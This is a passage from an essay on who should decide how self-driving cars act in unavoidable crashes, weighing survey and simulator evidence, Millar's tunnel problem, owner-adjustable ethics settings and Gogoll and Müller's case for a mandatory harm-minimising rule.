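The researchers took $p$ = 0.158 from German birth statistics and used it to calculate $\pi$ from $\lambda$. They estimated $\pi$ at 40.1 per cent, which corresponds to about 57 per cent of people reporting "both or neither". To check that participants had understood the instructions, they gave a second group the opposite statement about birthdays, and the two groups' estimates agreed within the margin of error.

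The concealed answers were thus hardly more selfish than the open ones. Given the margins of error, the study could have missed a difference of up to about seven points, but the result does count against the idea that most of the professed altruism is for show. However, it concerns pedestrians facing a group, and nobody tested drivers in the same way. The method also gets honest answers because nobody can work out what any one participant thinks, so it gives a percentage and no information about Helen.

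### Steering in a simulator

In virtual reality studies, people act instead of giving an opinion. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues seated 105 people in a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles came out of a fog in one or both lanes, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

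The researchers then fitted a model that gives every obstacle $i$ a single number $v_i$, its "value of life". Leaving aside small corrections for the lane in which the car starts, the model predicts that a participant will spare obstacle $i$ and hit obstacle $j$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_i - v_j)}}$$

With four seconds to decide, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, which in the model means a 65.5 per cent chance that a participant spares the boy rather than the man. Across all obstacles, the model correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of choices in the slower trials and 80.8 per cent in the faster ones.

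Most of this success comes from easy cases, which makes it a weaker basis for presuming what a driver would do than it sounds. A cruder model that gave every human being the same value predicted 91.2 per cent of the slower choices, so distinguishing children from adults added almost nothing. The fuller model did well because nearly everyone would rather hit an object than a person. Its predictions were much less certain for choices between one human being and another, which are the ones that matter in a dilemma.

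Sütfeld and colleagues also pooled all the participants, and they left out three whose decisions contradicted the model more than half the time. Removing them makes sense when looking for a typical pattern, but these three matter most to someone who wants to presume a driver's choice, because a car that used the model would regularly act against their decisions. Sütfeld and colleagues want the ethics of self-driving cars to match human decisions in the same context. Keeling (2017) objects to this aim in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Even if that aim is right, a model of the typical participant doesn't show what a particular driver would choose.

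In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) analysed the choices of 189 people, two thirds of them men, with an average age of 24. Participants travelled along a virtual mountain road at 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose a lane, either hitting a group of people or driving towards a chasm. Each participant faced groups of every size from two to seven. They chose the chasm in 52 per cent of cases to save two people, 57 per cent to save three, 63 per cent to save four and about 70 per cent to save five or more.

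Of these participants, 39 per cent chose the chasm every time and 20 per cent saved themselves every time. Another 17 per cent saved themselves when the group was small but chose the chasm once the group reached a certain size. The remaining 24 per cent followed no consistent pattern.

These shares are unlikely to be due to chance. If all the participants had been alike, and each had chosen at random every time with the overall percentages as the odds, only about 6 per cent would have chosen the chasm all six times, and about 0.2 per cent would have saved themselves all six times. The real figures are so much higher that participants must have had different and fairly steady preferences. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that drivers have a choice of their own that someone else could presume.

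The evidence comes from one session of about 14 minutes, though, so it does not show that the same people would make the same choices a year later. Bergmann and colleagues point out that nobody in the simulator had to overcome a survival instinct, and that the trials may have seemed like arithmetic problems. They also did not test the original tunnel problem, since the smallest group had two people.

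A further set of trials came closer to testing attitudes to risk. Bergmann and colleagues assumed that a kneeling man would seem more likely to be badly injured than a standing one, because his head is lower. Participants spared the kneeling man rather than a standing man in 62 per cent of cases. They spared a child rather than a standing man in 90 per cent of cases, but rather than a kneeling man in only 79 per cent. The likelihood of injury therefore seems to affect people's choices, but these results don't show exactly how to weigh one risk against another, as Helen's car would have to. Bonnefon's surveys leave out uncertainty, and the Düsseldorf sketches specify that somebody dies.

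People's choices in a dilemma can depend heavily on whether they read about it or act it out in virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment on the footbridge case in which about 10 per cent of people who read the story endorsed pushing the man, while up to 70 per cent pushed him in virtual reality. For road dilemmas the difference appears to be small. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions in two studies and found only minor shifts in behaviour, although participants said they could put themselves in the situation more easily in the realistic version. The agreement is reassuring about the surveys, but it could also mean that virtual reality, which puts nobody in danger, is closer to a questionnaire than to a crash.

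### Without a brake pedal

The simulators provide only limited evidence about drivers' reflexes. Participants in both experiments could change lanes but could not brake, which many drivers would surely try first. They also knew that something was about to appear in front of them. In Sütfeld's experiment, they only had to press a key, while a driver has to move a foot or turn a wheel.

Even so, participants made more mistakes when they had less time. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of trials with a four-second limit and 12.0 per cent with a one-second limit. Sütfeld and colleagues count these collisions as mistakes because nobody would plausibly have wanted them. A person who picks a lane at random will be right half the time, so an error rate of 12 per cent suggests that about 24 per cent of the hurried choices were guesses. Some participants made the mistake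 by steering out of the safe lane, others by failing to move.

Helen has roughly one second to react. If forewarned people with their fingers on the keys guess that often, her likely reaction in the tunnel may not express any preference. To detect a real choice between victims, an investigator would need a record of the braking and steering in an actual crash, and a way to establish who was in each path and whom the driver had seen. Even this evidence would be ambiguous, because a driver who swerves away from a child and into a cyclist may have chosen to spare the child, or may have turned away from whatever she noticed first.

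Even if somebody could predict Helen's reaction, she might not want her car to copy it. In two experiments in Mayer's thesis, people judged crashes that had already happened. They rated a human driver's action as more justifiable than the same action by a self-driving car with the same results, and the gap shrank when Mayer made the car seem more human. In one of Bonnefon's surveys, however, people found self-sacrifice equally moral whether a driver or an algorithm chose it, so Mayer's finding may not hold for every kind of crash. But it gives some reason to think Helen might forgive herself for freezing and still expect better of the software.

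### From a crowd to one driver

Predicting how a group will divide is much easier than predicting what one member will do. Suppose a researcher knew that Bergmann's shares held for the whole country. His best guess about Helen would be that she would always choose the chasm, because that is the largest class, but the same guess would be wrong for 61 per cent of drivers. Similarly, a language model could reproduce every percentage from the Moral Machine and still predict individual drivers' choices poorly.

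Personal details did little to help predict participants' choices in Frank and colleagues' first study. The analysis included sex, age, driving licence and frequency of car use. Women and older people were less likely to sacrifice the pedestrian, while holding a licence and driving often made no detectable difference. If 30 per cent of men would sacrifice the pedestrian, the estimated effect implies that about 20 per cent of otherwise similar women would, so the best guess for either is that they would not. Even with perspective and time pressure included, the analysis scored only 0.10 on a measure of fit where 1 means perfect prediction.

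This is discouraging for attempts to infer a driver's choice. An "ethics bot" would have far more information about Helen than her age and sex, and it might infer her choice more accurately. But none of these experiments compared what people had done in the past with what they chose in a crash.

When the choice was between saving one occupant and saving five or ten people outside the car, majorities in Bonnefon's, Bergmann's and the Düsseldorf experiments favoured the larger group, whether they answered questions or steered. Without information about a particular driver, it would be reasonable to presume that she agrees, with perhaps a three in ten chance of being wrong. That presumption would be about what she thinks is right, since many of the same people would rather buy a car that protects them. But when there is one life on each side, the survey results conflict, so there is no majority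 to rely on.

Half a minute with a drawing gives people little time to make a considered choice. The experiments also told participants that people would die, or left the outcome vague, when a real choice would depend on how likely each person was to survive. To find out what people would choose on reflection, researchers would need to give them the facts about airbags and impact speeds, let them think it over, and ask them again some weeks later to see whether their answers had settled.

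That leaves the driver's stated choice, which nobody needs to guess. Bergmann's results suggest that perhaps three quarters of drivers would answer consistently, and a manufacturer could get their answers by giving each buyer a similar 15-minute session in a simulator. The manufacturer would have to ask about risks as well as deaths, let the buyer say that she wants everyone treated alike, and ask again when her circumstances changed. The other quarter of drivers would also have a setting recorded, but they might have contradicted it in the next trial.

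## Arguments for following the driver

If the manufacturer of Helen's car had tested her in a simulator before selling it to her, it would know what she wanted the car to do in a crash, but it would still need a reason to build the car that way. Writers on crash dilemmas have offered four reasons: Helen may die in the crash, she would make the choice herself in an ordinary car, somebody has to answer for the result, and reasonable people disagree about what the result should be.

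### A decision about one's own death

Jason Millar made the best-known case for the driver in his 2014 essay for Robohub. His argument runs as follows:

1. The tunnel problem has no correct answer that a designer could find and build into every car.
2. For the person in the car, it is an end-of-life decision. Even if the crash would only injure her badly, it is a deeply personal moral question.
3. Nobody may impose an answer to such a question on the person it directly concerns, except in very special circumstances.
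4. Nothing about the tunnel problem makes it one of those exceptions.

Millar concludes that designers should leave the decision to the driver wherever they can. He borrows this principle from medicine, where doctors should not impose decisions on patients. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether the staff should try to restart her heart. Doctors who override such decisions are guilty of paternalism, and Millar calls the equivalent in engineering "paternalism by design".

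Millar doesn't expect drivers to agree with each other. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child, someone devoted to animals might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer, and most people might choose not to swerve. He considers all of these choices reasonable. He also doesn't want designers to ask owners about every possible crash. Doctors can sometimes assume consent, and he thinks designers should likewise ask only about matters serious enough to need an answer.

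Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argues that a device acts for whoever set it, and rejects the common view that artefacts are morally neutral. If Google's engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, it acts for Google, even when the passenger believes he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar thinks this is paternalistic even if the program happens to match the passenger's wishes, because Google left him out of the decision. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the uncertainty about whom a machine acts for the "moral proxy problem".

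If Millar is right about this, his argument supports some kinds of presumed choice much better than others. A car that correctly guessed Helen's choice from her gifts to a children's hospital would still have left her out of the decision. A manufacturer that could have asked her when she bought the car has no good excuse for guessing.

The main difficulty with the argument is that the child's life is also at stake. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, discussed Millar's proposal on Practical Ethics, the Uehiro Centre's blog. A reader named Paul adapted the earlier kidney comparison to object that letting the owner choose is like letting one of two patients decide who gets an organ they both need.

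Millar would let the passenger decide rather than Google because the passenger's life is at risk and the engineers' lives are not. But the child's life is at risk too, so by the same test the child has an equal claim to decide. The argument supports taking the decision away from the engineers, but it doesn't support giving it to the driver.

Millar replied to the blog's readers that he had devised the tunnel problem to show the limits of engineers' moral authority, and that letting owners override safety settings for their own benefit was "most definitely not my intent". His claim about engineers still holds despite the objection. But giving the decision to a legislature would respect those limits just as well as giving Helen a control in her car, and a legislature can at least take account of pedestrians.

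The driver's claim may also be weaker than the child's. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) notes that an owner may expect her car to put her safety first, but adds that the occupants arguably should bear more or all of the risk because they brought the car onto a public road.

### Giving up only one's own life

Suppose the argument covered only drivers who would sacrifice themselves. Helen is alone in her car, and she sets it to hit a wall rather than a child. The child benefits from her decision, so nobody needs the child's consent.

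Crisp points out that few people would say a driver was wrong to turn into the wall and save the child, while some would say that she kills the child unjustly if she drives on. He infers that a driver who wants to minimise her risk of acting wrongly should sacrifice herself, and that, other things equal, cars should be programmed to do the same. Another reader of the blog replied that people approve of the sacrifice because the driver makes it freely, and that few of them would approve of forcing it on her. That seems right, and it supports Millar, because it means the driver's consent matters even when the outcome is the same.

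Lin reaches a similar view through a case with many more lives at stake. Your car is on a narrow road beside a cliff when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round the corner, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers all 30 people including you and the bus driver, or it can drive off the cliff and kill only you. If each person has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, braking kills ten people on average. Lin accepts that driving off the cliff may be the most ethical choice and that you might choose it yourself. But he thinks the act would be "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not", and it would not be voluntary if the car did it without your consent and you had never known that it might.

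Helen wants a company to build a car that will drive her into a wall, but this is easier to defend than a request for help in dying. She wants to save the child, would be glad to survive, and could turn the wheel herself in an ordinary car. These differences weaken the objection that even this limited version asks too much of the manufacturer, since a patient's right to refuse a ventilator doesn't oblige anyone to help her die.

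False alarms are a more practical worry. Crisp mentions people who might deliberately step in front of cars to make them swerve, and one of his readers mentions a sheet of paper blowing across the road or a large box thrown for fun. In the earlier invented example, hitting the wall gives the occupant a 10 per cent chance of dying, and driving on gives the child a 30 per cent chance. With those figures, swerving lowers the expected number of deaths only if the probability that the object is a child is more than one third. Helen may be willing to swerve on weaker evidence, but she should know about the risk of false alarms before she agrees.

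### A poll of Robohub's readers

Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) opened a poll on the tunnel problem, and the next day Millar's essay invited readers to take part. Lin and the article on adjustable ethics in The Conversation later cited the results as evidence that people want to choose for themselves. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die* (2014) gives the figures, and its follow-up, *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), sorts the reasons readers gave.

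| Who should decide | Share of readers | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 44% | People should be free to make life-and-death decisions (55% of reasons) |
| Lawmakers | 33% | They can decide fairly and impartially (30%) |
| The manufacturer or designer | 12% | It understands the technology (63%) |

The 113 participants, 93 men and 20 women, were readers of a robotics website who chose to answer, and 43 per cent of them were between 25 and 34. Some had probably just read Millar's essay, which argued for letting the driver decide and made no case for lawmakers. Even in a random sample of this size, a gap of 11 percentage points between passengers and lawmakers could easily be due to chance. The gap between passengers and manufacturers is too large for that, so the poll does show that these readers didn't want manufacturers to decide.

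Bracanović cites the same poll, in which 64 per cent of respondents would have hit the child. The last row of Helen's table, on what "most people" would choose, is therefore based on the answers of about 70 people.

*Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life*, a later version of Millar's argument published in The Conversation, cites a recent poll, presumably the same one, as a sign that designers who claim moral authority may make cars less ethical or at least less trustworthy. A poll can measure trust, but whether the cars would be less ethical depends on the arguments, not on how many readers agree with them.

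### What drivers do today

Of the readers who wanted the car to swerve, 14 per cent said it should do what a person would do. This suggests a different argument for following the driver. In an ordinary car, the driver's steering affects who gets hurt. People don't normally lose a choice just because a machine does the work. Someone who buys a dishwasher, for example, still decides which plates go in it. A self-driving car that ignored its driver would take her choice away, so it should do what she would have done.

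In an interview with Lin, the radio presenter Scott Simon made the case for leniency towards human drivers. He said there is news nearly every month of a driver who couldn't stop in time, and that people don't usually blame that driver for saving his own life, even if others die. Lin answered, in *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, that a human driver's crash is a reflex, while programming a car amounts to "pre-scripting the accident".

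Designers can't claim the leniency that the law gives a startled driver. In an example from Lin's chapter, a self-driving car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car's software is designed to avoid collisions, so it turns right, which spares its occupant whiplash but lets the truck hit the children. A frightened human might have done the same, but the programmer wrote the rule at a desk, perhaps a year earlier. Lin thinks her decision could count as premeditated homicide if she foresaw such a case, or as gross negligence if she overlooked it.

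Lin is writing about programmers, but the objection applies equally to an owner with an ethical knob. Letting owners choose the setting moves the premeditation from the programmer to the owner. If Helen sets her knob to egoistic, she has decided in advance that a stranger should die in her place.

Premeditation removes the excuse of panic, but Helen needs an excuse only if what she planned was wrong. Some philosophers would say that a driver may drive on in the tunnel, because she didn't put the child on the road and has a right not to sacrifice herself. If that's true, Helen does nothing wrong by planning to drive on. If driving on is wrong and people merely forgive it in a panicking driver, planning it is much worse than doing it in a panic. The leniency Simon describes doesn't show which view is true, since people could have either reason for not blaming the driver.

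Continuity also has consequences that few passengers would welcome. Lin mentions studies in which drivers instinctively turned away from a coming crash, which usually exposes the passengers to it. A car that copied this reflex would protect the person in the driver's seat and endanger the passenger beside her. The appeal to present practice is therefore more plausible for what a driver would decide with time to think, but drivers in real crashes almost never have that time. The appeal doesn't apply to robotaxi passengers, who wouldn't be steering in an ordinary taxi either.

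### Who answers for the result

In his article on adjustable ethics in The Conversation, David Tuffley recommends letting owners choose how their cars respond in a crash, partly because of liability. He reasons that if a manufacturer programs a car to do the least harm and the car kills someone, the manufacturer has decided that this person should die and may be liable for the death. With a personal ethics setting, each owner would select a crash preference in advance. This would shift liability from the company to the owner, because whoever makes the decision should answer for the result.

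Manufacturers have an obvious interest in this argument, but the public may have one too. When a machine injures someone, it can be hard to find a person who is answerable, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) connects settings that users choose with narrowing that gap. If Helen chose the setting, the child's parents could at least question her about it.

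Tuffley himself raises the main objection, that people could still fault the manufacturer for offering the choice. A company that sold a car with a switch for ignoring red lights could hardly escape blame by pointing to the customer who pressed it. The manufacturer also tests the brakes, writes the software that recognises the child, and may set the speed at which the car approaches the tunnel. With the child 30 metres ahead, Helen's car could have stopped easily from 50 km/h. If the software set the speed at 100 km/h where children might cross, that speed endangered the child before Helen's setting had any effect.

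A defender can reply that Helen and the company may share responsibility, with Helen answering for her selection and the company for the options and how well the car carries them out. This is fair, but it relieves the company of much less responsibility than Tuffley's argument implies. Governments also have a more direct way to keep liability from holding back a useful technology, and it doesn't require giving anyone a knob. Tuffley reports Lin's suggestion that legislators could limit car makers' liability as they have limited that of vaccine makers, because the public benefits when people get vaccinated.

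Even with shared responsibility, the argument shows only that Helen should answer for her choice if she has one, not that she should have one. Similarly, a bank robber should answer for the robbery, but that doesn't mean he should have been free to commit it.

Some owners would also be unprepared for the responsibility. Contissa and colleagues describe the ethical knob as giving the passenger a "task (and burden)", and Tuffley observes that the user would be solely responsible even if she had never worked out a code of ethics for such situations. The argument is strongest if Helen knew what she was choosing. If she never touched the factory setting, or a program guessed her wishes from her shopping, most of the responsibility goes back to the company that set the default or wrote the program.

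### A menu for people who disagree

Participants in Robohub's tunnel poll were divided over whether to hit the child or swerve. The question was easy for 47 per cent of those who would hit the child and about 51 per cent of those who would swerve. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll participants choose random chance over informed decision* reports that in another poll, 52 per cent favoured minimising overall harm by spreading it between pedestrians and passengers, 20 per cent wanted to minimise harm to pedestrians at the passengers' expense, and 13 per cent wanted the reverse.

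Someone who takes this disagreement seriously might argue in three steps:

1. Thoughtful people disagree about whom the car should protect, and nobody has shown which of them are right.
2. Where that is so, neither a company nor a government should impose a single answer.
3. One setting for every car would be a single answer, so each driver should choose her own.

Millar thinks the tunnel case has no right answer, but he also says it would be absurd to let an owner choose a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range. He prefers to say that there is a right answer which nobody has yet identified. On this view, people know enough to rule out the sexist program, but they should leave the remaining options to individuals because any of those might be correct.

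The most serious objection, which the sexist program illustrates, is that a menu could let owners pick their victims by age, sex or race. In Lin's example of the girl and the grandmother, some people would spare the girl because she has her life ahead of her. Lin replies that the code of the IEEE, an engineers' association, commits its more than 430,000 members not to discriminate by age, as well as by race, religion, gender or disability. He thinks a car that chose to hit the grandmother because she was old would do what the code prohibits. Bracanović makes a similar point about owners, arguing that for a follower of Kant, a setting based on attitudes to race, sex, ethnicity or age is as unacceptable as a selfish one.

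Removing those categories from the menu would answer much of this objection, and German law already bars such weighting by personal characteristics. The ethical knob has no such categories. But some settings could discriminate without mentioning anyone's age or race. Lin describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under a rule of least harm, the car would hit the rider with the helmet because he is more likely to survive, and so penalise him for being careful. One of the four options on the menu that Tuffley took from Lin is to minimise legal liability. Where courts base compensation partly on lost earnings, an owner who chose this option could be setting her car to hit a poor person rather than a rich one.

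It is also unclear who should limit the settings owners can choose, and on what grounds. Paul, the reader who proposed the organ comparison, denied that everyone agrees even about the sexist program, because some feminists would argue that a woman must never die to save a man. If disagreement alone gave owners the right to choose, they would also have to be free to choose by age and sex. To exclude those settings, a regulator needs a principle such as the equal worth of victims, whether or not every driver accepts it. The regulator must then explain why Helen may count her own life for more than a stranger's if their lives have equal worth.

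Helen can want to live without thinking that the child matters less, just as a parent can rescue her own daughter first without thinking that other people's daughters are worth less. A preference for white pedestrians over black ones can't be explained so innocently. This makes self-protection more respectable than prejudice, but it doesn't give Helen authority over the child, because the child's parents have an equally innocent preference for saving the child instead.

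For the same reason, letting every driver choose still imposes an answer on other people. If Helen's setting sends the car straight on, she imposes her answer on the child. When people disagree about speed limits, societies don't let each driver set her own, because other people have to walk beside the road. The consequences of most owners choosing to protect themselves are another argument for a common rule.

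### What a driver may still choose

Most of these objections do not apply when a driver travelling alone chooses to take on more danger herself. She may instruct her car in advance to expose her to more danger than the general rule would, but not less, and only if this reduces the danger to someone else and increases it for no one else.

Suppose the general rule sets the continuous ethical knob at $x = 0.5$, where $x$ is the weight given to Helen's life and $1 - x$ the weight given to the child's. Swerving would kill Helen with probability 0.5, and driving on would kill the child with probability 0.3. The weighted risk is 0.25 for swerving and 0.15 for driving on, so the car drives on. If Helen has lowered $x$ to 0.3, the weighted risks are 0.15 and 0.21, so the car swerves. She could lower the weight of her own life by any amount, but could not raise it above 0.5.

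In Millar's original tunnel, where one person is certain to die whichever way the car goes, the general rule produces a tie. Any reduction in $x$ breaks the tie in the child's favour, and Helen, the only person who loses, has agreed to it. The tie doesn't also justify letting Helen favour herself. An impartial observer has no preference, so the child's side has as much reason to decide as she does, and the child hasn't agreed to anything.

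Planning such a sacrifice makes it more deliberate but not worse. The setting doesn't rank strangers by age or sex, and Helen doesn't have to justify a risk that only she takes on. The manufacturer would still be accountable if the car drove her into a wall to avoid a cardboard box. Formosa's proposal for mandatory defaults with limited user control would allow such a setting, although it could also allow broader ones.

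Helen's agreement would have to meet the standards that doctors apply to consent. She must understand what she is choosing, including how often the car may mistake an object for a child, and she must be able to change her mind. Nobody may pressure her, so insurers couldn't offer a discount to drivers who agree to let their car hit a wall. If her son gets in, the setting must switch off, because she can't agree to sacrifice his life.

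Few owners may ever use such an option. In the Robohub poll, 36 per cent said the car should swerve and kill them, but saying so in a poll is easier than signing a form when buying a car. People in Bonnefon's surveys also preferred to buy cars that would protect them. If an owner doesn't use the option, someone other than the driver has to decide what the car should do.

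## One rule for every car, or none

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that if owners chose their own crash settings, most might choose to protect themselves, which would make the roads more dangerous for all of them. They want a mandatory ethics setting, a single crash rule that the state imposes on all cars. Bracanović quotes their wording of the rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" The government would put the rule into an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly.

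Most arguments for sparing pedestrians require the person in the car to give something up for a stranger. Gogoll and Müller claim that a selfish person who thought it through would want the rule too.

### The same people ride and walk

Some invented numbers show how that could be true. A million people live in a region where every car drives itself, and all of them ride and walk equally often. In 1,000 unavoidable crashes each year, a car must kill either its one occupant or three pedestrians.

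If every car protects its occupant, 3,000 pedestrians die each year, so each person's yearly risk is 3 in 1,000. If every car minimises deaths, 1,000 occupants die and the risk is 1 in 1,000. Everybody is safer under the second rule, including people who care only about themselves.

But each of them has a reason to cheat. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, describes their example of a road user called Johanna. Even if she believes that everyone else has chosen to minimise harm, she has a strong reason to set her own car to value her life above all others. In the invented region, her car would then never kill her, and other people's cars would spare her when she was on foot, so her risk would be zero. If everyone else protected themselves and Johanna minimised deaths, she would face a risk of 3 in 1,000 as a pedestrian and another 1 in 1,000 as an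 occupant.

| Johanna's yearly risk of death, per 1,000 | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Johanna protects herself | 0 | 3 |

Protecting herself lowers her risk by 1 in 1,000 in both columns, so it is better for her whatever the others do. But if everyone protects themselves, they each face a risk of 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

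Gogoll and Müller's example, as Pan reports it, involves three people and two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 if each car protects its own occupants and 1 under a mandatory rule. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses.

A thousand dilemmas a year among a million people is unrealistically high. Road crashes of all kinds kill about 1.35 million people a year worldwide, or roughly one person in 6,000. If there were one dilemma a year instead of 1,000, every number in the table would be a thousand times smaller, but Johanna would have the same reason to cheat.

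The size of the groups matters more. In Millar's original tunnel, one person dies whichever way the car goes. If all 1,000 dilemmas were like that, everyone's risk would be 1 in 1,000 under either arrangement, so a common rule would make nobody safer. The argument applies to the tunnel only when the risks differ. If hitting the wall gives the occupant a 10 per cent chance of dying and driving on gives the child a 30 per cent chance, everyone's yearly risk is 0.3 in 1,000 when all cars protect their occupants and 0.1 in 1,000 when all cars minimise expected deaths.

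If Johanna is calm and well informed but looks after her own interests, she will choose self-protection if asked how to set her own car, and harm minimisation if asked which rule all cars should follow. Both are considered choices, and neither is a mistake. A legislature that imposed harm minimisation could therefore claim to be following drivers' considered choice, since it had asked what they would choose for everyone.

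### How many people would cheat?

The worst outcome in the table requires everyone to be selfish. If a share $s$ of cars protect their occupants and the rest minimise deaths, the average yearly risk per 1,000 people is

$$1 + 2s$$

Gogoll and Müller expect $s$ to grow. According to Bracanović, they argue that people who start out willing to sacrifice themselves would realise that selfish drivers were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch.

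The best evidence on how many people would start out selfish comes from *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants said which program they would want in their own car. In the UK, 45.7 per cent wanted the car to save the most lives and 23.4 per cent wanted it to save its occupants. In Japan, 56.9 per cent wanted it to save pedestrians and 15.6 per cent wanted it to save its occupants.

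If 23.4 per cent of cars in the invented region protected their occupants, the average risk would be about 1.5 in 1,000, much closer to the best outcome than the worst. But when the UK participants imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, the share who wanted to save the occupants rose to 57 per cent, which would bring the average risk to 2.1 in 1,000. Nobody in the survey learned what other people had chosen, so the results can't show whether generous owners would switch after learning that their neighbours hadn't been generous.

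### People who never drive, and people who never walk

The example assumes that everyone rides and walks equally often, and real people don't. Let $g$ be how often Johanna rides compared with the average person, and $f$ how often she is on foot near traffic. Her yearly risk per 1,000 is $3f$ if all cars protect their occupants and $g$ if all cars minimise deaths, so the rule is in her interest only if

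$$3f > g$$

For somebody who never rides in a car, the rule reduces a risk of 3 in 1,000 to zero. She gains more than anyone else, and under a system of personal settings she would have no setting to choose. Somebody who rides in cars but never walks beside a road would face no risk if all cars protected their own riders, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 under the rule. With these numbers, a person who rides an average amount gains from the rule only if she walks more than a third as much as the average person.

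Someone who never walks has no self-interested reason to accept the rule. Imposing it on her could still be justified on the grounds that pedestrians never agreed to her car's setting, but that is a moral argument and doesn't need game theory.

Families who ride together also complicate the bargain, because under a rule that minimises deaths, people's protection depends on how many are in the car. With three pedestrians ahead, a car carrying a family of four would drive on into them, just as it would on a selfish setting. A car carrying only a widow would go into the wall, and so would one carrying a father and his child, killing both to save three strangers. The rule therefore gives people a reason to travel together. If every car carried two people, the rule would cut the average risk only from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

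Parents might still want the rule if they thought of their children as pedestrians too. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked people in the UK to imagine a young relative who would often be on foot, half wanted a car that saves pedestrians, up from 23.4 per cent. In Japan the share rose from 56.9 to 74.3 per cent. People's choices depended heavily on whether they pictured their family inside or outside the car. Under Gogoll and Müller's argument, they would consider both situations together, in proportion to how much their family actually rides and walks.

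### What the rule should minimise

"Harm" also has to mean much the same thing to everyone. The example avoids this problem because the only harms in it are deaths, and each death counts equally. Anyone writing a real rule would have to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and whether a large chance of a moderate injury is worse than a small chance of a fatal one.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Under a rule that minimises expected deaths, the car would swerve every time. Such a rule would tend to direct crashes towards people in sturdy cars, including those who had paid extra for protection. These people might reasonably ask whether the rule was still in their interest.

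People in different countries also favour different rules. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked which program all cars should have, 55.3 per cent of the UK participants chose saving the most lives, while 54.6 per cent of the Japanese participants chose saving pedestrians. Both rules would save the pedestrians when one occupant faces three of them, so either would end the prisoner's dilemma in the invented region. But when a car carrying four people meets a single pedestrian, the first rule would save the occupants and the second would save the pedestrian.

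The researchers also tried to estimate the monetary value of these preferences. They asked participants to choose repeatedly between two cars with different programs and prices, then fitted a statistical model to the answers. For people in the UK, switching from a car that saves the most lives to one that saves pedestrians was equivalent to adding £10,700 to the price, while for people in Japan it was equivalent to taking £4,180 off. The British figure is an extrapolation, because the prices on offer differed by at most £8,000, but the two groups' preferences clearly differed.

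Two countries could adopt different crash rules, just as they have different speed limits, but people within a country would still disagree. Almost 45 per cent of the UK participants wanted some rule other than saving the most lives. A person can prefer any common rule to a world of selfish cars and still object to the one her government picks. Disagreement about harm is therefore less damaging to Gogoll and Müller's argument than it might seem. The bargain has several possible versions, and people will argue over which to adopt.

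### Buyers who stay away

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the state could solve the social dilemma by imposing the rule, as it requires parents to immunise their children before they start school. But they warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented. Participants in their survey were much less willing to buy a regulated car than an unregulated one, and people who don't buy self-driving cars will keep having ordinary crashes that those cars would have avoided.

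A harm-minimising rule could increase deaths overall by putting off a small share of buyers. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year. Self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them if everyone used them, which is about the most optimistic estimate, and the rule would prevent 5 more. If the benefits are proportional to the number of users, the rule leads to more deaths once it puts off more than 5 in every 905 buyers, or about one in 180. The rarer real dilemmas are, the fewer lives the rule can save and the fewer refusals it takes to cancel that benefit.

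Because dilemmas are rare, refusing to buy a self-driving car is also a poor choice for the buyer. If she kept her ordinary car, she would accept a risk of death about ten times higher to avoid a tiny chance that a self-driving car would sacrifice her. She might refuse anyway, because these dilemmas are frightening to imagine, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues expect them to influence people's decisions disproportionately. But a fear based on a mistake about the odds may fade as people get used to the cars, and a government could delay the rule until most people had a self-driving car.

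Takaguchi and colleagues call the possible loss of life a "utility paradox." To test how various rules would affect sales, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy a driverless car.

| Average likelihood of buying | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No particular crash program specified | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| All cars save the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| All cars save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |
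| All cars save their occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |

The UK participants were no keener on a rule that always saved the occupants than on one that saved the most lives, and in Japan the occupant-saving rule scored lowest of all. Fear of being sacrificed by the car was therefore probably not the only reason people stayed away. Perhaps they dislike having any single rule forced on them. They may also have lost enthusiasm simply because they had just read about cars killing people. The survey can't separate these explanations, because participants answered the first question knowing only that the cars would need some program for collisions, and read about the particular programs afterwards.

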